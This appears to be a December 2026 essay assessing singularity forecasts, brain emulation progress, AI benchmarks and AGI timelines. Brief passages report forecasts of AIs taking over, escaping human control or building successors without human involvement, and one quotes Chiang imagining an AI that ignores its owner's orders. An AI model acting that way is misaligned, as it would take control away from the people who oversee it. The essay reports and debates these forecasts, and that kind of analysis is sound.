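They expected brain science to be slow because of what they called the "complexity brake". As researchers learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each discovery reveals more to explain. Progress is also irregular. In an extract in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that major breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". Nobody had predicted when researchers would discover that connections between neurons can strengthen with use, or that the brain can reorganize itself.

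Copying a brain would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird: nobody could simulate its flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. AI built from scratch was brittle in 2011. A program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in other games, and a medical program full of facts about the body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

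Under the complexity brake, as under Naam's difficulty exponent, each step is harder than the last, but Allen and Greaves did not estimate by how much. Research that keeps getting harder can still stay on schedule if companies keep spending more, as Moore's law shows. AI Impacts objects that without comparable measures of progress in neuroscience and AI, nobody can tell whether slow progress means missing a particular date.

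### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not seem to have read the book whose title he had borrowed. He compared the law of accelerating returns to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. Individual technology projects are likewise unpredictable, but the price of computing follows a smooth curve. He also repeated his point that new methods replace exhausted ones.

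The comparison is weak, because physicists can derive the behavior of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules, and nobody has a comparable derivation for the growth of technology. It also doesn't address Allen and Greaves's main objection, which was about software, because the smooth curve is for hardware.

Kurzweil's argument about the genome is better. The genome contains the brain's design, so the design cannot contain more information than the genome. According to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he calculated that the genome's three billion pairs of genetic letters make six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. He estimated that compression would reduce this to about 50 million bytes. Since the brain has around 100 trillion connections, Kurzweil concluded that its wiring must be massively repetitive, with about a billion similar pattern-recognizing units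 in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If every circuit were unique, as he took Allen to mean, the design would fill hundreds of trillions of bytes.

That figure is about right. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where 100 trillion connections lead would fill 450 trillion bytes. But each circuit can be unique without having its own design. Identical twins share a genome and still have different fingerprints, because chance also shapes a growing body. Experience then changes the brain further, as Kurzweil acknowledged. Building a mind may require only the 50 million bytes of design, while copying a particular person requires the wiring, which is nine million times as much data.

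A short design can also be very hard to work out. A gene of a thousand letters largely determines the shape of a protein, yet researchers worked for half a century before AlphaFold 2 could predict such shapes. The biologist PZ Myers, who wrote the Gizmodo piece, called Kurzweil's reasoning "awfully bad logic" in 2010. The neurologist Steven Novella pointed out on the website of The NESS (2010), a skeptics' society, that Myers and Kurzweil agreed that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone and that researchers have to examine the brain itself.

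Kurzweil wanted researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the larger modules connect, and then use the brain's methods in AI. He denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He added that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. This was his best answer to Allen and Greaves, but he did not develop it.

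### A simulation the size of a cat's brain

Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets engineers simulate systems they do not understand. Uploading depends on the same idea. Naam examined uploading in an essay at the back of his novel *Crux*, and reprinted much of the essay in his first 2014 post. He fully believed uploading was possible, but expected it to be harder than its supporters thought.

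Naam began with the computing power needed to simulate a brain. A supercomputer with 147,456 processors had simulated 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), roughly the size of a cat's brain. The simulation ran about 600 times slower than real time. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and well over 100 trillion synapses. Naam assumed that computers become 100 times faster every ten years, and concluded that a machine able to simulate a human brain at full speed should be on the market by roughly 2035 to 2040.

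His dates are slightly cautious by his own figures. If we count synapses, simulating a human brain requires about 6,700 times more computing than the cat-sized simulation used, which would take 19 years to reach at his rate. If we count neurons, it requires 37,500 times more, which would take 23 years. The cat-sized simulation dates from 2009, so a human-brain simulation should be possible between 2028 and 2032.

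Naam mistakenly credited the simulation to "IBM's 'Blue Brain' project". Vu (2009), in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, reports that IBM's Almaden laboratory and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory carried it out. Dharmendra Modha of IBM led the team. Blue Brain was led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram in Lausanne, Switzerland. It began in 2005 as a partnership with IBM, but relations soured when Modha started a competing project, according to a book excerpt by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*.

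The two projects also had different aims. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) explains that Markram wanted to study brain disorders and eventually build a conscious machine, while Modha was working on brain-inspired electronics for the Pentagon's research agency. Markram was furious about Modha's announcement and wrote to IBM, copying reporters, that the cat simulation was "a scam". The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) summarizes his technical complaint that Modha's "point neurons" had no branches and no detailed ion channels, the molecular gates that produce a neuron's electrical signals. Modha (2009) had not claimed to have built a working animal, and wrote that his earlier rat-sized simulation "does not sniff cheese".

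The mix-up affects Naam's argument because he went on to criticize Blue Brain's neurons as too simple. That criticism fits Modha's neurons but not Markram's, each of which consisted of hundreds of interacting electrical compartments. Blue Brain's weakness was its wiring. Nobody had a map of the cortex, so Markram's team assumed that neurons connect at random where their branches touch. Seung also complained that neither project had a clear test of success, without which anyone can run a huge number of equations and call the result a brain.

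Markram promised a simulated human brain by 2019, and Modha thought a human-sized simulation might run in nearly real time by then. The closest attempt so far, which Schons describes in *Building Brains on a Computer*, came in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. It averaged 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and the researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain.

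Measured by synapses multiplied by speed, the Fudan run did about 30 times as much as the IBM run fifteen years earlier. Naam's rate would have given a factor of 1,000. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different model neurons. Simulating every synapse at full speed would take another factor of 600 to 1,200. Computers would reach that level by about 2039 at Naam's rate, which is within his range, but not until the 2050s at the pace of the previous fifteen years. Schons blames the slow speed on communication between processors, which spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

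### The map and the missing parts

Even with a fast enough computer, uploading a person would require a map of their brain's wiring. Naam wrote that the best scanners that leave the brain unharmed cannot distinguish anything smaller than a clump of about 10,000 neurons, and he saw no sign that they would distinguish single synapses within a century. His friend Kenneth Hayworth, at Harvard, had built a machine that could map brain tissue in enough detail. It replaced the blood with a plastic that stiffened the tissue, cut slices 30 nanometers thick (a few thousand times thinner than a hair), and photographed them with an electron microscope. A newer version burned the tissue away 5 nanometers at a time. Both methods kill the patient, though Naam thought this might not trouble someone who was already dying.

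The physicist Richard Jones reached the same view in *Your mind will not be uploaded*. He expected researchers to map all of a person's neural connections in the coming decades, but only in a dead brain cut into sections. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) confirm in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that mapping is still destructive.

Naam was less sure that a map would be enough. The simulated neurons lacked receptors for substances such as serotonin and dopamine, which real neurons use to signal to one another. Painkillers, alcohol and antidepressants all work through receptors, so he asked whether an upload could get drunk on virtual wine or wake up with virtual coffee. The model also left out glial cells, which biologists once thought only supported neurons but now think contribute to cognition. It left out electric fields too, through which a neuron can make a neighbor fire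 without a synapse between them. The brain's overall electrical activity also affects single neurons.

Naam compared the model's neurons with an amoeba, a single cell smaller and simpler than a human neuron. Amoebas hunt and remember where they found food, so they seem to process more information than the simulated neurons did. This does not prove the simulation was too simple, because an amoeba has to do everything with one cell, and much of what a neuron does keeps it alive without contributing to thought.

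He admitted that every missing feature might be unimportant, since engineers simulate bridges accurately without simulating each molecule. But he expected that nobody would know until someone tried. Early uploads might suffer from a mental illness or a flaw too subtle to notice, so he planned to let someone else go first.

Zanichelli and colleagues still list glial cells, hormones and the chemicals that adjust neurons' activity among the features that might matter. They call the question of which details a faithful copy needs "central" and "unresolved". They propose to settle it by collecting complete data on very small animals, so that researchers can add or remove one feature of a model at a time and see whether it behaves more like the animal.

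### A mind needs somewhere to live

Stross raised a different worry in his 2011 essay, in a passage quoted by the blogger Bill Garthright (2011). He argued that people did not evolve to exist as "brains in a vat", and he suspected that the hardest part of uploading would be "the body and its interactions with its surroundings".

To illustrate this, he quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1993 imagined an uploaded person in a computer network populated by AIs. The person's mind would need a simulated body, and every piece of data would have to be translated into objects that body could see or touch. Moravec compared such a person to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins. The simulation would cost money, so many uploads would have an economic reason to strip out whatever made them human. Even an upload that worked perfectly might therefore not provide the kind of life the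 person had paid for.

Current research supports Stross in part. Zanichelli and colleagues include a body in their plan for emulation, because a brain constantly receives sights, sounds and hormones and controls movement. They report that such bodies are not yet standard in brain models. But virtual bodies already exist for worms, and models that use them reproduce some of the worm's behavior. Missing data about the neurons is a much bigger obstacle. A person would presumably notice a poor imitation of a body much sooner than a worm would, so Stross could still be right about human uploads.

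### From a fly to a person

In 2009 IEEE Spectrum said that nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water. Fifteen years later, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley did almost exactly that. Other scientists had spent five years mapping the wiring of all the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain, producing what is called a connectome. The Berkeley group turned the map into a computer model and fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. According to Schons, the activity spread through the network and matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced one act of feeding and one of grooming.

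This is the best evidence so far for Cannon's view, because the model's neurons were very simple and its behavior came largely from a copied map. The LessWrong post *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* notes that the group also shuffled the strengths of the connections, and concludes that a brain's structure alone constrains much of what it does. But the model had no body and could not fly, learn or court a mate. The researchers also silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with feeding.

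The worm *C. elegans* suggests that a wiring map alone may not be enough to emulate a brain. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986, yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation. Part of the reason, Seung explained, is that nearly every neuron in the worm is its own type and may need its own model. The map also did not record which synapses excite the next neuron and which inhibit it. Recording the neurons' activity is difficult too, because the worm's head swings as it crawls. Schons reports that the best recordings capture about half the neurons in immobilized worms and under a third in worms that can move.

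Researchers have started to map wiring and record activity in the same animal. One group recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish during behavioral tasks and then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. For mammals, the largest such dataset covers a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex. The Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, says in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that it played a leading role in reconstructing the wiring. A whole mouse brain is more than 400 times as large as that sample, and a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's.

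The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent maps of small animals. At that price, mapping 86 billion human neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. The real cost would be higher, because large neurons take longer to trace. Software traces them, but people have to find and correct its mistakes, which can take 40 hours for a single mouse neuron.

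| Project | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse connectome, as estimated in 2023 | $7 billion to $21 billion for checking, plus $200 million to $300 million for imaging | Up to 17 years |
| Mouse connectome, as estimated in 2026 | $100 million to a few hundred million | About five years |
| First human connectome | About $100 billion | No date given |
| First convincing mouse emulation | About $1 billion | 2030s |
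| First human emulation | Tens of billions | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

The 2023 figures come from Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics*, as Schons reports them, and the others are his own. The figure for mice dropped sharply because of three inventions. Laboratories can now swell brain tissue with a polymer until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and they can give each neuron its own combination of colors. A program from Google also cuts human checking about 80-fold. Schons's price for a human emulation is lower than his price for the connectome it would presumably need, so he seems to assume that mapping will keep getting cheaper. He says his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

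Measuring what the neurons do may be harder than mapping them. The best optical methods record the activity of a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce nearly a million times as much data. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recordings of single neurons will cover only part of large brains for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

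Schons doubts that AI will remove these obstacles quickly, because researchers have to grow, fix, cut and scan real tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can do it. The field is also tiny, with fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on brain emulation, according to an estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues. Even success would not give Naam's readers what they hoped for, because the first human emulation would probably combine data from many brains and so be a generic person without any individual's memories.

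Naam's view of uploading has therefore held up well. He overestimated how much faster computers would affect when uploading would arrive, but he was right that scanning would remain fatal and that nobody would know which details to include.

### AI without a theory of the brain

Allen and Greaves were also right about the pace of neuroscience. NIH's *Inventing the Future* (2025), the American government's research plan for the field, still calls a deep understanding of the brain "one of the greatest challenges of our generation". But developers had built capable AI systems by 2026 without that understanding.

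Allen and Greaves wrongly assumed that people have to understand intelligence to write the software for it. Engineers make a language model by training a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, not by writing knowledge into it. The training produces abilities that they could not have programmed and often cannot explain. This is the third route that Allen and Greaves considered, creating something from scratch, and the complexity brake did not stop it.

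It also answers their comparison with birds. Simulating a bird's flight requires knowing how all its parts work together, but an airplane flies without feathers or flapping wings. Schons uses the airplane to explain why language models are not models of the brain, since they produce humanlike sentences with an architecture quite different from a brain's.

In a 2011 comment on the LessWrong post *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a reader identified a weakness in the argument. The reader thought Allen was too focused on copying human intelligence, and suspected that by the time an AI could infer that a tightrope walker has excellent balance, general AI would probably not be far off. Today's chatbots easily answer questions that require such inferences, and the OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 were language models too.

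Allen and Greaves could reply that they were writing about software "that could spark the singularity", and that no software has done so yet. Language models also learned from text that people wrote, so they draw on the results of human thought without copying its mechanism. Their abilities remain uneven, and they may still lack something that only neuroscience can supply. But Allen and Greaves cited the brittleness of AI as evidence that it could not become broadly capable without a theory of cognition, and AI has become far more broadly capable without one.

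Kurzweil was also wrong to expect that methods learned from the brain would guide AI. Artificial neural networks take their name and basic idea from neurons, but AI's progress since 2011 has come much more from computing power and training data than from brain scans.

The success of language models brings uploading no closer. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none, because it would reproduce the brain processes that produced the diary. A diary contains far too little information to reconstruct those processes, however capable the AI.

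## How the forecasts have fared and what the writers say now

Vinge, Kurzweil and their critics made their best-known forecasts between 1993 and 2021. By December 2026, enough time had passed to compare what each had predicted.

| Writer | Year | Forecast | Date given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, then the end of the human era | 2005 to 2030 | Still possible until 2030 |
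| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI, then a merger of people and machines | 2029 and 2045 | Neither date has come |
| Allen and Greaves | 2011 | A singularity must wait for a deep understanding of the mind | Not by 2045 | AI has become broadly capable without that understanding |
| Stross | 2011 | Humanlike AI is unlikely, and so is any takeoff | None | Companies sell assistants, as he expected, but the assistants also help to build better AI |
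| Sterling | 2013 | "It's just not happening" | None | Most of his reasons are out of date |
| Naam | 2014 | Human-level AI is far off and will not improve itself explosively | "quite a long time" | Nobody has seen a hard takeoff, but some leading researchers expect human-level AI within three years |
| Hertling | 2014 | A soft takeoff that ends in a civilization of AIs | About twenty years after the first general AI | Experts disagree about whether that AI exists yet |
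| Chiang | 2021 | Civilizations improve themselves, but computers will not | None | AI does a growing share of AI research, with people still in charge |

Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He was too early, as language models still made mistakes in simple addition in 2023. His wider range ran until 2030, six years after his death in 2024. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 seemed extreme to many AI researchers in 2005, but it is now close to what several heads of AI laboratories expect.

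Allen and Greaves were the only doubters in the table to name a year, and they took it from Kurzweil. Naam's "quite a long time" could mean fifteen years or a hundred. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, fifteen years after his posts, both he and Kurzweil could claim to have been right. Doubts without dates are therefore hard to prove right or wrong. No singularity has occurred in the twelve years since Naam's posts, as he expected, but Kurzweil didn't expect one by now either.

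Marcus is a skeptic who did give a date. In July 2026 he doubted that future generations would pick out any single moment as the singularity, and wrote that if there is one, it will not come this decade. That timing is consistent with Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045.

Believers who give dates can also be proved wrong. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. According to Naam, in its fast version, by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person months. He compared this task length with the 16 minutes he had derived from OpenAI's records, and concluded that the scenario was too optimistic by a factor of more than a hundred.

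The two figures measure time differently. The scenario's figure is based on the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist may work up to ten times as fast. The forecasters had warned that real work might differ from the benchmark in this way, and they have since revised their dates. But even after a tenfold adjustment, the original scenario predicted much faster progress than has occurred.

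### How near human-level AI is

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is the best-known test of whether AI can do ordinary paid work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and judges decide whether the results are at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Zvi noted in *AI #175* that scores rose sharply in mid-2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for the newest version, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

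Human-level AI would not need to score 100%, because a second freelancer would not match the first every time either. But AI still falls short on nearly six projects in ten, and a client who cannot tell which ones has to check them all. Freelance projects also suit AI better than most jobs do, because they come with instructions and a clear end. An employee often has to work out what needs doing, remember what happened last month and deal with colleagues.

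Progress in mathematics has been even faster. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Zvi reported in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI alone released solutions to 90 of the top 500 problems on a different list. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. Common Dreams connects this announcement with the alarm Alexandr Wang of Meta expressed a few days later.

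Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching long enough. The count leaves out other parts of mathematics, such as deciding which questions are worth asking or inventing a theory that others will use. It also measures fame more than difficulty, since some problems appear in many papers because many results depend on them.

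Naam accepts that machines already have "narrow superintelligence" in games and are acquiring it in formal mathematics. He says this is because answers in these fields are easy to check, so a program can produce unlimited practice problems and find out at once whether it solved them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks AI research is more like mathematics than this suggests, because in both a persistent machine can collect many easy gains that people have missed. He therefore expects AI to go from useless to superhuman at improving AI as suddenly as it did in mathematics. His comparison is a good reason to doubt that today's weak results in AI research will last, but experiments in that field take much longer to check than proofs do.

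Forecasting tests judgment in fields where nobody can prove an answer. Metaculus is a website that scores people and programs on their predictions of real events. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in the site's Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) described a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots, close enough to count as a tie. The gap had been 20 points a year before the spring 2026 round.

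Those questions came from May to August 2026, so the answers were known within months. The contest does not show whether machines are good at forecasts that take decades to settle, such as Kurzweil's. Forecasters also answer questions that someone else wrote, and they don't have to act on the answers.

All these tests take place on a computer. Robots have improved too, though less evenly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, so clumsy robots do not count against it, but they do affect how fast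 AI could change the world, since someone has to build the chip factories and power stations.

The job market shows little sign of machines that can replace most workers. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off well over a million people a month in total.

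Employment is a slow and unreliable measure of what AI can do. Companies may take years to reorganize around a machine that could already do the work. They may also cut jobs too early. In Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a physicist who helped set up the University of Surrey's AI institute warns that executives may dismiss workers "long before AI has proved capable of replacing them". If so, even the figure of 5,000 a month overstates what AI can do.

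### Whose dates, and for what

The heads of AI laboratories usually give dates for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", a machine that can do the kinds of thinking ordinary people can, before 2028. He called the figure provisional and was confident only that the chance was above half, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). His colleague Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026).

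Hassabis means a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training one only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few people could pass that test, so Legg's machine might arrive years before Hassabis's. Unlike Good's machine, neither has to surpass people at everything.

A writer for Prospect argues that the idea of AGI is arbitrary because it covers whatever mental tasks are measurable, commercially useful and perhaps within reach, and leaves out others such as empathy. This is a fair criticism of AGI as a description of the human mind. It matters less for an intelligence explosion, which requires a machine that is good at AI research but doesn't require it to have empathy.

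Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports a forecast that is closer to Good's argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement. The article also explains why the last few tasks may be slow to automate. Coders may soon no longer need to write code, but building a leading model can also involve negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitized.

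Some forecasters expect it sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that an AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than half. He would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028, unless people slow development down. He reports that Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Zvi thinks some people are overreacting to recent evidence by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

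Legg, Hassabis and Clark all work for companies that benefit when investors believe AGI is close, which is a reason to be cautious about their forecasts. But that incentive cannot explain Legg's date, because he gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2028 in a 2011 interview, before Google bought DeepMind. Allen and Greaves published their essay the same year. If Legg turns out to be right, his forecast will have been a better guide to the timing than their essay.

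### Sterling's hangover

Sterling saw no sign of the singularity when he dismissed it in Edge in 2013. By 2023 ChatGPT had made AI a popular obsession, and he picked out three images that captured the mood: Roko's basilisk, an imaginary future AI that punishes everyone who failed to help create it; the shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, which people had begun to draw with a smiling mask to represent a language model; and the paperclip maximizer. He saw the excitement as a carnival and expected a hangover to follow.

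He still forecast that no singularity was coming, but he had changed his argument. He could no longer say that nobody who mattered wanted to build such a thing, so he treated the enthusiasm as a mania that would pass. AI shares did fall sharply in the autumn of 2026, but machines can keep improving while investors lose enthusiasm, as happened that autumn.

The Live Science writer similarly thinks AI will probably become "an expensive disappointment", because leading models cost so much to train and run but are still unreliable and can't learn continuously. He describes how a serious cyberattack might bring lawsuits, scare investors and prompt demands for a pause, leading to another "AI winter" like the downturns of the 1970s and early 1990s. He would rather spend the money on specialized systems such as AlphaFold 2.

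His warning about cost is plausible, though prices have fallen quickly. In April 2026, Naam wrote in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* that the price of using a model had dropped by as much as a hundredfold in less than a year. An AI winter set off by an attack would also be an unusual kind of disappointment, because governments would be stopping the technology for being too powerful.

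### What the other novelists say

Naam has changed his argument more than any of the others. In 2014 he thought companies had little reason to build sentient machines, and he used chemistry to estimate how hard it would be to design a better mind. His newsletter's archive lists nothing between May 2020 and April 2026, when language models became widely useful. When he returned, he no longer relied on the argument about sentience. He wrote of "incredible incentives" to improve AI and expected the improvement to continue with "no wall in sight". He still thought that AGI had not arrived and that superintelligence was not near.

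Naam's evidence has also changed, and he now uses company records and experiments. In October he pointed out that OpenAI's researchers were each using 124 times as many AI tokens as before but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is a better argument than an analogy with molecules, but it does not prove that the models added little, because a shortage of computers could have limited the number of experiments however good the models were.

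Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually. He doubts that this will accelerate into superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, an interview from November, Naam (2026) compared AI to the printing press and rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons. He read his interviewers a papal bull of 1501 that called for control of the presses because they could spread evil books as well as useful ones. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up in America hearing how its government had lied to his father, and he fears a monopoly on AI more than its spread. He would reconsider if he believed a single AI model could pose a material risk of human extinction.

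This preference partly depends on his forecast. If AI improves gradually, several companies can stay close together and check one another. After a hard takeoff, a company that was a few weeks ahead might stay ahead permanently.

Chiang has kept his position, but his focus has changed. In his 2021 essay he asked whether a computer could make itself smarter, and by January 2025 he was asking whether language models think at all. *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Crockett, 2025) records his view that they reproduce patterns from the internet but "don't become capable of actual reasoning", and that more data and computing power bring diminishing returns. He added that giving the models a calculator or a search engine does not help enough, because the program that controls these tools is still unreliable.

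The mathematics of 2026 is hard to reconcile with that. A language model that solves problems mathematicians had failed to solve for decades is reasoning in any sense that matters for Good's argument. Chiang's remark about tools also doesn't hold when the tool can check the answer. The model may be wrong nine times out of ten, but if it runs each attempt through a proof checker and publishes only those that pass, the published proofs are reliable. Chiang is still right about questions whose answers no tool can check.

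Chiang compared a language model to a printer that produces bumper stickers reading "Baby don't hurt me", which comes no closer to feeling pain if it prints faster or in bolder type. He thinks digital beings with experiences are possible in theory, but that nobody knows how to build one or is likely to do it by accident. His argument is about feelings, so AI systems that prove theorems do not refute it.

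Stross has said less about the forecast. *Welcome to May 17, 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that the singularity in *Accelerando* was extrapolation, because "the direction things were going in was obvious in the late 90s". A novelist can extend a trend without expecting it to continue, so this doesn't show that he now believes in the singularity. In August he still denied that language models are sentient, and he has not publicly revised his 2011 statement that he expected no takeoff of any kind.

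Cory Doctorow often writes about AI on his blog, Pluralistic, but mostly as a financial bubble and an excuse for employers to replace workers with software that does the job badly. Schroeder and Hertling have made no widely reported statements about the singularity in 2025 or 2026.

Mark Pesce, a futurist based in Australia who knew Vinge, has moved a little towards the believers. Vinge called him a "Gradualist" because he expected a long run-up to the singularity. In *peri singular*, Pesce (2026) still accepts the label but writes that change is beginning to come faster than people can manage.

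### Doubting the people who make the forecasts

Several skeptics in the autumn of 2026 were more interested in who was making claims about AI than in the technology itself. The Prospect writer was dismayed that when two Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction, journalists assumed that the people who build AI must understand it best. The writer argues that boosters and doomers both advertise the industry's power, and that critics from other fields get less attention. The risks the writer takes seriously include theft of creative work, lost jobs and the political power of a few companies.

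The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein was blunter, writing, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," and blaming "technofascists" for the real danger, according to Common Dreams. Chiang also worries about who controls AI. He asked Crockett whether anyone would want ExxonMobil to own a machine that does exactly what it is told, and whether ExxonMobil would buy one that ignored its orders and did what was best for the world.

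These political arguments are serious and would still apply if no machine ever surpassed people, but they are not evidence about whether the forecast is right. Scott Alexander pointed out to Chiang in 2018 that a company can exaggerate its product for money and still be roughly right about where the technology is going. Prescod-Weinstein's claim that there is no risk at all needs a reason why the progress of the past two years must stop.

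*Lossy self-improvement* revives Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. It grants that models are getting much better at every narrow task involved in building a leading model, but predicts that the growing complexity of these systems will hold them back. In support, it quotes a claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a poor measure of creativity, because one may protect a new kind of engine and another a slightly different bottle cap. Still, the brake makes more sense here than it did in 2011, when Allen and Greaves applied it to the study of the brain. AI developers could ignore that research, but they can't build a better AI system without dealing with the complexity of the current one.

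In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) suggests a more careful way to doubt. He describes people who expect three things soon: AI that automates AI research, machines far more capable than any person, and a transformed world. He observes that each expectation combines a claim about direction with one about speed and scale. A skeptic can therefore accept that AI is heading towards automated research and still doubt that it will get there in two years, or that a century of progress will follow in ten years.

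### The word, the takeoff and the distance

The doubters have won the argument about the word "singularity," but people, including Altman, use it more than ever. Kurzweil's own 2024 book treats it as a metaphor that involves no literal infinity, according to the outline in expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The technical terms that were supposed to be clearer have also become imprecise. Naam complains that people now use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from an assistant that helps a researcher to a machine beyond human comprehension, and he has had to sort its meanings into five types.

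Nobody has yet observed a hard takeoff. AI went from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years, which is astonishing but better fits the definition of a soft takeoff. This is only weak evidence against a hard takeoff, because that prediction is about what happens after machines can do AI research by themselves. In April 2026, Naam noted that the lead for most capable model had changed 14 times in a year among four companies, and that none had used its lead to speed up its progress. METR's November study of Anthropic suggests that Anthropic, one of the four, may since have begun to do so.

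The claim that Naam rejects has also changed. In 2014 he argued against an ascent "in the blink of an eye". In September 2026 he described a fast takeoff as a rise to superintelligence "in a year, months, or even days", and saw no sign of one coming soon. Many current forecasts have the rise taking several months, which is too slow for the usual definition of a hard takeoff and too fast for a soft one. Naam now doubts those forecasts too, which is a bolder claim than he made in 2014 and one that events could refute much sooner.

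The doubters have done badly at predicting how far away advanced AI was. Sterling wrote in 2013 that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. Whether or not he was right about self-awareness, their abilities have clearly advanced. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Naam's September essay, was unsure whether there would be an intelligence explosion but expected the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" either way.

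What remains of the claim rests mainly on the gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam calculates that the usual extrapolation from benchmark scores gives task lengths 33 times those that OpenAI's models manage in practice, and 41 times those at Google. He acknowledges that exponential growth can close such gaps quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the length of real tasks doubled every four months, AI would need about twenty months, until the middle of 2028, to reach in practice what the benchmarks now imply. Naam replies that growth has been nowhere near that fast, since he found that task lengths at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months of records from one company cannot settle the matter. Even tasks of several hours, though, are much shorter than the weeks or months that a full research project takes.
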